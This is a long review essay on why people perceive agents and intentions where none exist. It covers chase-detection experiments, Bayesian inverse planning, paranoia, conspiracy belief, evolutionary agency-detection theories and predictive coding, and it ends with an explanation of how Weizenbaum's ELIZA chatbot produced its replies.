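Someone who sees darts pointing at a disc might guess that the experimenter has a hunt in mind and report one to be agreeable. Verbal descriptions, like those in the 1944 experiment, can't rule this out. Tasks in which seeing a hunt makes people perform worse provide better evidence, because people trying to do well have no reason to fake an impression that hinders them. Darts that pointed at the disc made participants worse at detecting a real pursuer. When participants moved a disc of their own through the display, they avoided the darts that faced it, although those darts were moving at random. This suggests that the effect is perceptual, much as a line drawing of a cube looks solid even to someone who knows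 the paper is flat.

Detecting a chase takes effort, however, even though it is perceptual. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports an experiment comparing the search for a chase with the search for objects of the same colour. Each extra object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the colour search. Viewers had to check the objects a few at a time to find the chase, which did not immediately stand out.

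### Working back from a path to a goal

These experiments identify cues but do not show how a viewer infers a particular aim from a movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this inference as a problem of probability. A planner starts with a goal and works out a path to it. Someone who wants to reach a café and knows there is a wall in the way, for example, will walk round the wall. An observer sees the path and has to work back to the goal. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. It relies on a principle of rationality, which is the expectation that agents will plan more or less sensibly to get what they want, given what they believe.

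By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing a path is

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(path | g) × P(g)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(path | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take that path. The denominator sums over every goal g that the observer considers. The rule explains why surroundings matter. If a walker swings left across an open square, the observer should suspect a destination on the left, but the same swing is much weaker evidence of one if a wall blocks the direct way to the right. In an earlier version of the theory, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) also used the inferred goal to predict what an agent would do when the obstacles changed.

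Whether an observer sees an intention depends on which possibilities the observer considers. Suppose a dot starts halfway between a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and takes ten steps. The observer assumes that a dot aiming for a square will step towards it 80% of the time. But this dot has no aim, and a coin toss decides each step. The dot happens to go right six times and left four.

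P(path | blue) = 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.00042

P(path | red) = 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.000026

The path is 16 times as likely if the dot is aiming for blue as if it is aiming for red. An observer who considers only these two goals, and starts with no preference between them, will be 94% sure that the dot is aiming for blue. But a dot that moved by coin flips would take this exact path with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is more than twice the probability for a dot aiming for blue. If the observer gives "no goal" the same starting probability as each square, the result is 69% for no goal, 29% for blue and 2% for red.

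This path was ordinary. Ten tosses come out exactly even only about a quarter of the time. If an observer hasn't considered that there may be no goal, any other result will make them at least 94% sure that one particular square is the goal.

| Random steps | "No goal" left out: at least 94% sure of one square | "No goal" included: some goal judged more likely than none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% of paths | 34% of paths |
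| 40 | 87% of paths | 4% of paths |

An observer who considers the possibility of "no goal" still makes false alarms, especially after only a few steps. With more steps, this observer makes fewer errors, while an observer who doesn't consider that possibility becomes confident more often.

Some experiments don't offer participants "no goal" as an explanation. Heider and Simmel told their second group to see the shapes as people and asked why the triangles fought, which made it hard to answer that they hadn't been fighting. This doesn't show that viewers ignore that possibility when they are given no such instructions. Inverse planning doesn't require them to ignore it either, since a modeller can include "no goal" as a hypothesis.

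### Chases that were not there

Some people seem readier than others to see intentions. In 2024 Santiago Castiello and colleagues, including Scholl, published a study of two such tendencies, paranoia (the belief that others intend harm) and excessive teleological thinking (ascribing purpose to events that have none). Castiello's account, *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision*, gives an example of teleological thinking: finding a deeper meaning in the Wi-Fi failing just before one sends an important email.

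Dolan (2025), in *Paranoia and teleological thinking tied to "social hallucinations" in vision*, describes four online experiments in which 623 people filled in questionnaires about paranoia and teleological thinking and watched displays of moving discs. In two of the experiments, they judged whether one disc was chasing another. People who scored higher on either tendency reported more chases where there were none, and Young (2025), in *Could paranoia be a visual issue?*, adds that they were more confident about these reports. In the other two experiments, participants had to pick out the chasing disc (the "wolf") and the one being chased (the "sheep"). High scorers were worse at this and, when there was no chase, more confident in the discs they wrongly picked. The researchers call such confident errors social hallucinations, and people who made them also tended to report hallucination-like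 experiences in daily life.

In the displays without a chase, the wolf pursued an empty spot that moved around the screen, as the John Templeton Foundation's *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* explains. This control keeps viewers from getting the answer right just by noticing that one disc moves more purposefully than the rest. It also narrows the error, since a viewer who thought a disc was pursuing something was right, and was wrong only in thinking that it was pursuing another disc.

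High scorers had trouble telling the sheep from the wolf. A lower threshold for reporting a chase should not cause this on its own, so poorer discrimination probably contributed too.

Paranoia was associated with trouble finding the sheep, and teleological thinking with trouble finding the wolf. Castiello suggests that paranoid people may see more victims of chasing and teleological people more pursuers. However, picking the wrong sheep is different from seeing too many sheep. The difference between paranoia and teleological thinking also comes from an exploratory analysis, and the two tendencies are closely related, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

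The evidence doesn't fully support Castiello's conclusions that both tendencies arise in perception rather than reasoning and that therapists might do well to work on perception. As Young points out, faulty vision could lead to suspicious beliefs, or suspicious beliefs could change how people see the discs. The researchers also allow for something in between. None of the experiments tested people with diagnosed psychosis.

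A later preprint, *Exaggerated Volatility Beliefs Drive Social Hallucinations in Paranoia*, argues that the cause may not be specifically social. Before the chasing task, participants in its two experiments did a reversal-learning task, in which they had to find the most rewarding of several options while the best one changed from time to time. The task had social and non-social versions and varied in difficulty. People high in paranoia more often abandoned an option straight after it had been rewarded, which makes sense if they think the world can change at any moment. They also made more high-confidence false alarms about chases, and their behavior in the learning task predicted how many.

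The preprint's abstract does not explain each step from expecting change to seeing a chase, but a plausible explanation is that viewers who expect change give little weight to evidence that should rule out a chase. When a disc heads towards another and then veers off, most viewers will take this as evidence against a chase. A viewer who expects everything to keep changing may instead think that the wolf has paused or switched tactics.

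The word "drive" in the title implies causation, which a comparison of more and less paranoid people can't establish. The computer models also explained the link with paranoia by how changeable people expected the world to be when the training had made change salient, but by how fast they revised that expectation when it had made the social setting salient.

Other work does support a general problem with changing circumstances. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* describes 693 people who did both a card task and a game with a partner. Those higher in paranoia stuck more with poor cards, were more uncertain about the partner, and were more rigid in attributing harmful intent. An August 2026 AlphaGalileo press release, *Research Points to New Therapies to Lessen the Severity of Delusions*, reported a comparison of 75 adults recovering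 from an acute psychotic episode with 71 people from the general population. At the start of the study, the patients expected much more change than the others. This result extends the finding to people with delusions, but it comes from a learning task, so it doesn't show that patients see more chases.

### On purpose or by accident

Someone who hears that a guest broke a vase knows that a person was involved, but not whether the guest meant to do it. *Hypersensitive Agency Detection*, in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, lists "intentionality bias" as a synonym for its title, although a person could be prone to one error and not the other.

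The term "intentionality bias" is associated with *It's no accident* (2008), in which Evelyn Rosset gave people short sentences about acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as breaking something. They judged more of these acts to be deliberate when they had to answer quickly. Rosset proposed that people take behaviour to be intentional by default and need further thought to recognise an accident. On this view, adults still have the first reaction but have become better at overriding it as they learned about accidents, and time pressure makes overriding it harder.

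Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow disputed this in their 2012 paper, *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*. Their evidence counts against the idea that people automatically favour intentions whenever they read about behaviour. It doesn't necessarily contradict the effect of hurry on judgements of Rosset's sentences, because people may default to intentions with some sentences and questions but not with others. But a bias that depends so much on the task would be weaker than a general rule of social thought.

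Time pressure can also change answers by making people guess, which would not show that they see intentions by default. Suppose that people with plenty of time call 30% of the ambiguous acts deliberate. If hurried people guess at random on a fifth of the sentences and answer the rest as before, the share rises to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%, although nobody has become more inclined to see intentions. Sentences about plainly deliberate acts can help detect such guessing. If people with time call 98% of those acts deliberate, guessing at the same rate would lower the figure to about 88%, whereas a stronger tendency to see intentions would not lower it.

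A sentence about a broken vase doesn't indicate what the guest intended, so neither answer is an error. People know that most vases break by accident, but also that most of what people do in a day, such as walking, cooking and talking, is deliberate. Assuming intention would therefore usually be right for everyday acts and wrong for breakages. To call this assumption a harmful bias, we would need to know how often it is wrong across the mix of behaviour people encounter.

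### Reading harm into a stranger's choice

It is often clear whether an act was deliberate but unclear what motivated it. Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, studied how people judge such motives in a game played for real money. One player, the dictator, received 50 cents and either gave half to the other player, the receiver, or kept it all. Keeping it all could reflect a wish to earn money or a wish to reduce the receiver's bonus. The receiver then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly the dictator had held each motive.

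The researchers gave 2,030 people a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. At least ten days later, 1,242 of them took part in a version of the dictator game in which they learned whether the dictator's social status was higher than, lower than or equal to their own. In another version, 1,308 learned whether the dictator shared their politics. Many people took part in both.

Receivers attributed more harmful intent to dictators of higher status and to those with different politics. The estimated odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as great for a higher-status dictator and 1.6 times as great for a political opponent. Lower-status dictators received much the same ratings as equals. The dictator's choice had a larger effect, with keeping all the money making the odds more than three times as great as sharing it.

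People with more paranoid thoughts also attributed more harmful intent, whoever the partner was. Saalfeld and colleagues had expected these people to react more strongly to a threatening partner, but found no such interaction. They conclude that paranoia lowers the threshold for detecting a social threat and does not distort the reaction to it. That may be right, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. In the politics version, the 95% interval for the interaction ran from −0.27 to 0.68, and its upper end is larger than the estimated effect of the partner's politics, which was 0.47.

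Nobody knew what the dictators had really wanted, so the experiment can't show whether the receivers were wrong. It does show that people interpret the same act differently depending on who did it. This difference could be reasonable if political opponents are more spiteful to each other. Saalfeld and colleagues use "paranoid attribution" for any attribution of harmful intent, accurate or not, although the term can suggest a mistake.

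Horita (2023), in *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, used a game in which greed could not explain a dictator's decision to harm the receiver. Dictators could give each player 50 cents or leave the receiver with only 10 cents. The harmful option still paid the dictator 50 cents in one condition but only 40 in the other, so those dictators had to give up money to harm the receiver. Of the 884 participants, 406 were receivers. More paranoid receivers expected more dictators to choose the harmful option, even when it cost the dictator money. These expectations can be checked against what dictators did, because real dictators made the choice. Harmful preferences are usually uncommon. Horita cites a meta-analysis that classified 12% of people as competitors, who want above all to come out ahead of the other person.

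Receivers could also refuse to rely on the dictator and take a certain 30 cents. The more paranoid receivers were no more likely to do so. The payoffs can explain this without assuming that these receivers didn't believe what they said. If a share p of dictators choose the harmful option, relying on the dictator earns 50 − 40p cents on average, which is less than 30 cents only if p is more than half. A receiver who expects harm from 40% of dictators is far more suspicious than one who expects it from 10%, yet both would expect to earn more on average by relying on the dictator.

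Careless answers can distort the results of all such online studies. In Horita's sample, the average paranoia score was about 6 on a scale from 0 to 40, so someone clicking at random would average 20 and appear very paranoid. The same person would leave the sliders for harmful intent near the middle, well above the typical rating. The distortion could be large. In the status version of Saalfeld and colleagues' experiment, participants who failed a comprehension question had about five times the odds of giving a higher harm rating, a much larger effect than that of the partner's status. Saalfeld and colleagues accounted for this in their analysis and checked that their results held without those participants. Horita let people continue only once they had answered such questions correctly. Carelessness could also distort the experiments on chasing, since a person who isn't watching the discs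 will both miss the sheep and report chases that aren't there.

Suspicion can also come from thinking too much. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. The friend may not have seen you, may have seen you and chosen to ignore you, or may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. Each explanation credits the friend with more elaborate thoughts about you than the one before.

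Alon and colleagues simulated players in a repeated bargaining game. A sender offers part of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The simplest purposeful sender offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. A craftier sender makes offers that look random, so that a naive receiver concludes that refusing won't change anything and accepts very little. A more sophisticated receiver anticipates this trick and can resist it. But when this receiver meets the simple sender, it mistakes straightforward offers for deception, reacts badly and loses money.

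The sophisticated receiver makes the same kind of error as the observer who considered only two squares. It allows for a crafty sender and a random one, but not for a simple sender who means what the offers suggest. Its reasoning is more advanced than the naive receiver's, and it would do better if most senders were crafty. Because the senders and receivers are computer programs, the results show that overthinking is enough to produce false suspicion, but not that it does so in paranoid people.

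### Conspiracies

A conspiracy theory attributes events to a group secretly working together for a bad end. Van Prooijen (2021), in *Injustice Without Evidence*, lists agency as an essential ingredient of conspiracy theories, along with patterns, groups, threat and secrecy. He cites a finding by Karen Douglas and colleagues that people who see more agency in Heider and Simmel's film are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. But seeing agency in the film isn't clearly a mistake, since it was made to tell a story, and the link might partly reflect a taste for stories.

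In displays with a known answer, the evidence that believers see absent patterns is weaker for conspiracy belief than for belief in the paranormal. *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* describes a task in which people looked for patterns in images. Those who believed more in the paranormal raised more false alarms, were more inclined to answer "yes" and were worse at telling real patterns from noise. Conspiracy believers showed a similar tendency, but it wasn't significant overall. Their false alarms were most evident when real patterns were common. The task also didn't test whether people saw an agent behind the patterns.

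Paranoia and conspiracy belief overlap, but *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* notes that paranoia is largely about threats to oneself. Someone can think the government faked the moon landings without feeling that anyone is following them.

Some conspiracies are real. Van Prooijen mentions Watergate, the Iran-Contra affair and Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. A person who dismissed every accusation of secret wrongdoing would have been wrong about all three. Questionnaires that list only unfounded theories measure false alarms (belief in conspiracies that don't exist) but not hits (belief in ones that do). To measure both, researchers would also have to ask about real conspiracies, preferably ones obscure enough that respondents don't already know the outcome.

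## Why agency detection might favour false alarms

Whether it is worse to believe in too many conspiracies or too few depends on how much harm each mistake does. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett used a similar comparison to explain religion. They argue that people evolved to detect agents on slight evidence because, for our ancestors, failing to notice a predator was far worse than running away from the wind. The resulting false alarms, in their view, helped give rise to belief in spirits and gods.

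### Sticks, snakes and spirits

Guthrie published the first version of the argument in 1980, and Barrett developed it from 2000 onwards. Andersen (2017), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, reviews the work of both. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. What people see and hear is often ambiguous, so they have to guess at its cause.
2. Of all the possible causes, agents matter most, because they can kill us, feed us or help us.
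3. Missing an agent usually costs more than reacting to one that isn't there.
4. Natural selection therefore favoured people who detected agents on slight evidence, although they raised many false alarms.
5. Some of these false alarms encourage people to believe in agents that nobody can see.

Guthrie writes that "perception is betting." In his example, someone walking in the woods loses little by mistaking a stick for a snake, but may lose a great deal by mistaking a snake for a stick.

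Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device (HADD). He expects it to be most active when people are hunting or think something is hunting them. Guthrie thinks people try human-like explanations first in almost every situation, dangerous or not. He also makes the bolder claim that religion is a by-product of this habit. Critics such as the anthropologist Pascal Boyer object that people quickly dismiss most false alarms. Barrett and Jonathan Lanman reply that false alarms can strengthen and spread beliefs a culture already has, even if they don't create belief in spirits.

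Guthrie thinks our sensitivity to agents is about right, although the word "hyperactive" suggests a fault. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns the toast may be set sensibly if a less sensitive one would sometimes miss a fire.

### The error-management threshold

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, treat HADD as a special case of error management theory, which holds that selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake. A short calculation gives the size of the bias.

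Suppose a walker hears a rustle and there is a probability p that a predator made it. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm (fleeing from nothing) and C_M the cost of a miss (staying when a predator is there), each measured against the right choice. On average,

cost of fleeing = (1 − p) × C_FA

cost of staying = p × C_M

Fleeing is the cheaper option when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

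p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the walker should flee only when a predator is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the walker should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1/101, or about 1%. When a rustle has a 5% chance of being a predator, fleeing does an average harm of 0.95 and staying does 5, counting one false alarm as 1. The walker should therefore flee, although 19 out of 20 such flights are from nothing.

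It is tempting to conclude that the walker should lean towards "yes", but that also depends on how common predators are. Let b be the share of rustles that predators cause. In signal detection terms, and with the usual assumption of two normal ranges with equal spread, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

c = ln[((1 − b) / b) × (C_FA / C_M)] / d′

The table shows how this applies to a walker with a d′ of 1.53, for whom a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

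| Rustles that predators cause | Best criterion (c) | Predators detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −1.57 | 99% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | −0.01 | 78% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | +1.50 | 23% | 1% |

Where predators cause one rustle in ten, the walker should flee from most harmless rustles. Where they cause one in a thousand, the walker does best with a strong bias towards "no", even though this misses most predators, because fleeing from every faint sound would do more harm than the occasional attack. Even with this bias, the walker would flee from about 50 harmless rustles for every predator detected. False alarms might therefore greatly outnumber real detections because missing a predator is much worse than fleeing needlessly. This difference in harm shows that selection favoured a bias towards "yes" only if dangerous agents were also common enough, which is hard to establish for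 our ancestors.

### Acting without believing

The calculation is about how to act rather than what to believe. A walker who puts the chance of a predator at 5% can think "it's probably the wind" and leave anyway, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Maij and colleagues compare error management with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as if God exists because the consequences of wrongly ignoring God would be so bad. The wager is also a reason to act a certain way whatever one thinks the odds are. So selection could have given people a low threshold for running away while leaving their beliefs accurate.

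Accurate beliefs would also be more useful, because the same belief guides many decisions. Someone who overestimated the chance of an agent behind every rustle would flee at the right times but would waste arrows when hunting. Andersen similarly questions how people could have hunted large game together if their detector was so error-prone that it filled the world with non-existent agents. Such hunting takes precise judgements about where animals and other hunters are.

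Guthrie could reply that people don't perceive probabilities. A walker sees a snake or a stick, not a 5% chance of a snake. If the walker has to jump before there is time to think, seeing a snake may be the easiest way to trigger the jump on slight evidence. This answers the objection for quick perceptual errors, but it is less convincing for a belief that persists after a second look.

David Maij and Michiel van Elk offer another reply in a commentary published with Andersen's article. They suggest that an evolved bias could affect behaviour without producing any belief that an agent is there, and propose looking for it in skin conductance or avoidance as well as in what people say they saw. This might explain why experiments fail to find the bias, but it weakens the explanation of religion, because a person who flinches at a noise without thinking that somebody is there has no encounter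 to attribute to a spirit.

### Frightening people in the laboratory

If HADD exists and danger intensifies it, frightened people should report more agents that aren't there. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants watched moving dots and said whether 12 of the dots formed a walking person. The researchers tried to frighten them by showing pictures of snakes and guns, or by playing Krzysztof Penderecki's *Threnody to the Victims of Hiroshima* instead of a calm piece by Edvard Grieg. In another experiment, participants heard the same two pieces while judging whether shapes like Heider and Simmel's were moving intentionally. In the last, participants explored either a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality and listened for voices in white noise.

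Threat did not significantly increase the leaning towards "yes" in any of the six experiments. People generally leaned towards "no" in the tasks with walkers and voices, and leaned slightly towards "yes" only with the shapes. They saw intention in 55% of clips of random movement and 10% of clips in which the shapes just bounced off things. False alarms were still common. Across the experiments, people reported an agent or an intention in 26% of the trials that had none.

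The fear was mild, however. Even in the basement, the most frightening condition, anxiety averaged only 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 in the desert. In one experiment, the threatening pictures made people no more anxious than the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches. Most of the experiments had about 30 participants, enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one. The threat was also unrelated to the task, since a picture of a gun does not make a cloud of dots more dangerous.

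Participants faced no penalty for mistakes, although the theory is about the consequences of mistakes. If the researchers had punished misses more than false alarms, participants could have leaned towards "yes" simply to avoid the larger penalty. Maij and colleagues credit this point to the psychologist Ryan McKay, who argues that a built-in bias is clearest when the two mistakes have equally bad consequences.

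In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) made the possible agents themselves threatening. Their 199 participants explored a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they perceived a being, although the forest contained none. The researchers led everyone to expect the same number of beings, but told some participants that the beings were hostile and others that they were neutral. Missing a hostile being is more harmful than missing a neutral one, so on the error-management account, expecting hostile beings should lower the threshold for detection, but participants who expected them did not make more false detections.

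Two earlier sets of experiments had found that threat increases agency detection, so the evidence conflicts. But in both, the threat was again separate from the task. The forest experiment connected the two and had a much larger sample than any of the experiments by Maij and colleagues, which makes its negative result more informative. The experiment cannot rule out that real danger increases agency detection, because participants knew that nothing in the forest could hurt them.

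### Expecting somebody

Andersen proposes a different explanation, based on predictive coding (or predictive processing). On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. This process roughly follows Bayes' rule, so expectations count for more when the evidence is poor. False detections of agents should occur mainly when someone expects an agent and cannot see or hear well.

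On this account, perception has no special bias towards agents. Andersen imagines a person in the dark whose shoe bumps into something. They will probably take it for a snake if they are in a snake pit and for a stone if they are in a quarry. HADD would bias them towards a snake in both places.

Expectation matters more when the evidence is poor. Suppose one person believes that 75% of displays contain a walker and another believes that 25% do. Both see a clear display that is 20 times as likely to occur with a walker as without one. The first person should be 98% sure of a walker and the second 87% sure, so both will say "yes". If heavy noise makes the display only 1.5 times as likely with a walker as without one, the first should be 82% sure and the second 33% sure, so they will give opposite answers.

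Experiments with the "God helmet" illustrate how expectation can lead people to feel a presence. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that the helmet's weak magnetic fields could make 80% of people feel one. A Swedish team led by Pehr Granqvist borrowed the equipment and ran a double-blind test, with the helmet on for some participants and off for others. The magnetic field made no difference, but suggestibility predicted who had unusual experiences. Persinger objected that the team had used the equipment incorrectly, and the team produced emails showing that he had approved its calibration and recommended how long to apply the field. A Danish team including Andersen later told participants that a sham helmet would make them feel a presence, and deprived them of sights and sounds. Some felt one, and spiritualists did so more often than a comparison group.

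Andersen and colleagues tested the theory more directly in 2019 with a virtual forest that contained no agents. According to Szymanek and colleagues' report on hostile beings, participants who expected many agents made more false detections than those who expected few. Poorer visibility also increased false detections, but much less than expectation did. Participants could have pressed the detection button more often because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. But they did not have to answer on every trial, so a press is better evidence that someone seemed to be there than a forced "yes" or "no" would be.

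The forest had no real agents, so it could not show whether expectation changed people's bias or their ability to tell agents from trees. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, separated the two. They showed 74 people two-second clips of moving white dots. In half the clips, 12 of the dots traced the joints of a walking person. In the other half, the same 12 dots moved in the same way but from scrambled positions. The researchers hid the 12 dots among 24, 48, 96 or 192 other moving dots. They told one group that each clip had a 75% chance of containing a walker, and told the other group 25%.

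The group that expected more walkers leaned more towards "yes" at every level of noise, and the difference was largest in the heaviest noise.

| Dots added as noise | Difference in response bias between the groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.79 |
| 48 | 0.83 |
| 96 | 1.38 |
| 192 | 1.55 |

The increase over the lightest noise was statistically significant only at 192 dots. Expectation also affected misses, as the group expecting few walkers missed more of the real ones.

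These effects are large by the standards of psychology, but small compared with what Bayes' rule implies for someone who believed the instructions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion is −1.1/d′ for a person who expects 75% walkers and +1.1/d′ for one who expects 25%, a gap of 2.2/d′. The actual gap in the heaviest noise was 0.53, which would be right only for people with a d′ of about 4. Such people can classify about 98% of clips correctly, and the walkers were much harder to see than that. Participants may not have fully believed the percentages, or may have noticed that about half the clips seemed to contain a walker. The 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study before the halfway point showed almost no effect of expectation. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the experimenters, because the people who knew the study's purpose could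 have done so most easily.

A participant who answers "yes" in this task may still not have seen a walker. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge that in heavy noise participants may have stopped relying on what they saw and answered according to the odds they had heard, which would be a reasonable guess rather than a false perception. They suggest adding a group that knows the true proportion as a baseline. Asking participants how vividly they saw each walker might also help.

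### What noise does by itself

Barrett expects the detector to become more active when evidence is ambiguous. But in the experiment with walkers, more noise made people more inclined to say "no", whichever percentage they had heard. In the basement and desert experiment, Maij and colleagues likewise found that louder white noise made people more inclined to say there was no voice. These results count against a fixed tendency to say "yes", and even more against one that grows with ambiguity.

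These results could occur even if noise did not make people more cautious. Suppose a participant says "yes" whenever an impression is at least one standard deviation stronger than the average for clips without a walker. The false-alarm rate is then 16% however noisy the clips are. If noise reduces d′ from 2 to 0.5, the share of walkers detected falls from 84% to 31%. The measured bias, c, shifts towards "no", from 0 to 0.75, even though the participant's standard has not changed. But a hair-trigger device would have lowered the standard as the evidence got worse, and there is no sign of that.

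The result also poses a problem for Andersen's predictive account. On that account, people who expected a walker in 75% of clips should have relied more on that expectation as the noise increased, and so become more inclined to say "yes". Instead, they became more inclined to say "no", as did the other group. The account correctly predicted that noise would widen the gap between the groups, but it needs a further assumption to explain this shift. Perhaps people are reluctant to report a person when nothing in the display looks like one, however likely one is to be there.

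Neither theory covers every case in which people sense an agent who isn't there, because both begin with a misreading of unclear evidence. Wilkinson and Bell (2016), in *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, describe people who "hear voices" that have no sound. One patient said, "I do not hear anything, I sense that I am spoken to." About half of deaf people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia also report voices, meaning that they sense someone communicating with them. These experiences are hard to see as mistakes about a faint noise.

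### Could the expectation itself have evolved?

Several scholars who replied to Andersen think that predictive coding is compatible with an evolved bias. The brain has to get its first expectations from somewhere, and natural selection could have supplied some of them. Maij and van Elk point out that people learn to fear animals and heights more easily than cars or guns, and that city children aged five and six fear monsters with claws but not, at first, the dangers of their own streets. If people are born expecting agents, Guthrie's argument can be restated in terms of predictive coding.

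An evolved expectation of agents could be used to explain any result. Granqvist and Frances Nkara note that a Bayesian model with a very high, unchangeable expectation of agents would be HADD restated in mathematics. The idea of an evolved expectation is useful only if it predicts something that learned expectation does not. Andersen describes an experiment that could help test this. Some people would look for agents in a virtual landscape and others would look for tumbleweed, but the landscape would contain neither. If fog increased false sightings of both equally, agents would have no special status. If it increased false sightings of agents much more, even though both groups expected the same number of targets, that would support an evolved expectation.

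The experiments with noisy walkers limit how strong an inborn expectation of agents could be. A powerful one should have shown most clearly in the heaviest noise, where people had the least evidence to correct it. A weaker expectation, or one that applies only to snakes, spiders and other ancient dangers, remains possible. Evidence that people spot snakes quickly is only weak evidence about whether they imagine a person in the bushes, since good detection of real snakes may reflect sensitivity rather than bias.

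### From false alarms to gods

If false alarms lead people to believe in spirits, we might expect believers to make more false alarms than sceptics. In 2013 van Elk found that people who believed in the paranormal reported seeing more walking figures in noisy displays than sceptics did. But the difference appeared only at low and medium levels of noise, not at the highest, where HADD should have had the most effect. Experiments with faces also gave mixed results. One team found that believers saw more faces where there were none, but van Elk found in 2015 that believers were better than sceptics at telling faces from houses.

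In 2016 van Elk and colleagues reported five experiments in which participants saw words about either humans or supernatural agents before looking for walkers or faces. Words about humans made agents easier to detect, but words about supernatural agents did not. Religious people differed from others in three of the five experiments. Guthrie objects that none of these experiments was designed to test whether people detect agents by default. This is fair, because comparing believers with sceptics cannot reveal a bias that both groups share.

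Later studies found no clear link between religious or paranormal belief and a bias towards answering "yes". Maij and colleagues combined four of their experiments, with 130 people, and found that neither religiosity nor paranormal belief predicted this bias, but seeing the world as dangerous did. The sample was poorly suited to testing the effects of religion, because average religiosity in the four experiments ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the 2026 experiment with walkers, Szymanek and colleagues also found that scores on a supernatural beliefs questionnaire did not by themselves predict bias.

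These findings weaken the claim that some people believe because they raise more false alarms. They do less to weaken the claim that a bias common to all humans made religion possible, since believers and sceptics would share that bias. That claim is harder to test, and social learning offers another explanation. Most religious people have never perceived a god or a spirit but learned about them from others, and the best predictors of religiosity include a religious upbringing and regular attendance at rituals.

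Guthrie replies that this leaves the origin of the beliefs unexplained, because somebody must have had them first. Andersen suggests that ideas about gods and ghosts spread because they are memorable and seem relevant to people's lives, and that false detections then help to sustain them. People who expect ghosts in a particular house at night are more likely to meet one there, and their stories give others the same expectation. Many religious practices also limit sensory information, as when people pray with their eyes closed or hold rituals in the dark. A person can ordinarily get up and discover that the tapping at the window is a branch, but has no such chance to check a ghost that appears only briefly and in poor light.

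The psychologist Aiyana Willard accepts Andersen's account but thinks it means agency detection has no special role in explaining religion. A skier who expects an avalanche will hear a rumble as one. If people detect ghosts in the same way, religious beliefs change what people perceive just as other beliefs do, and the main question is why people find explanations in terms of minds so attractive.

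When missing a real agent would do it serious harm, a sensible creature will often react to nothing. People do report agents that aren't there, in about a quarter of the agentless trials in the experiments by Maij and colleagues. But the experiments give little support to a general bias towards reporting agents, or to the idea that danger or ambiguity triggers one. There is much better evidence that expectation produces false detections. This makes it more plausible that belief in spirits produces false detections than that false detections produce the belief, though so far the main evidence that spiritual beliefs have this effect is the experiment with the sham helmet. Szymanek and colleagues told people to expect human walkers, and suggest repeating the experiment with people who expect ghosts.

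## Why people see agents in machines

Dots in noise and shapes in fog give people little information, so we should expect some mistakes. People can easily make out the replies of a chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech, but they can be unsure what produced those replies. They have credited even very simple programs with understanding.

### ELIZA

The first famous case was ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked, hoping that readers would stop being impressed by it.

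The program scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50. Some keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" could outrank "I", because people who complain about everybody usually have a particular person in mind. The program could then ask who that was.

Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and putting a reply together. One template matched any sentence in which "you" came before "me". It split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The program dropped the first part, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening, which produced "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any word, even a nonsense word, in place of "hate".

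In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types that her father is afraid of everybody, and the program responds with a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. She answers "Bullies." The program's next question is whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. It produced this question because "Bullies" contained no keyword. In such cases, it took a stored phrase that had followed the word "my" and put it into a ready-made question. The result makes it seem that the program has spotted a pattern in her relationships with men. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers got the original code running again. With Weizenbaum's published script, the code reproduced this conversation except in two places.

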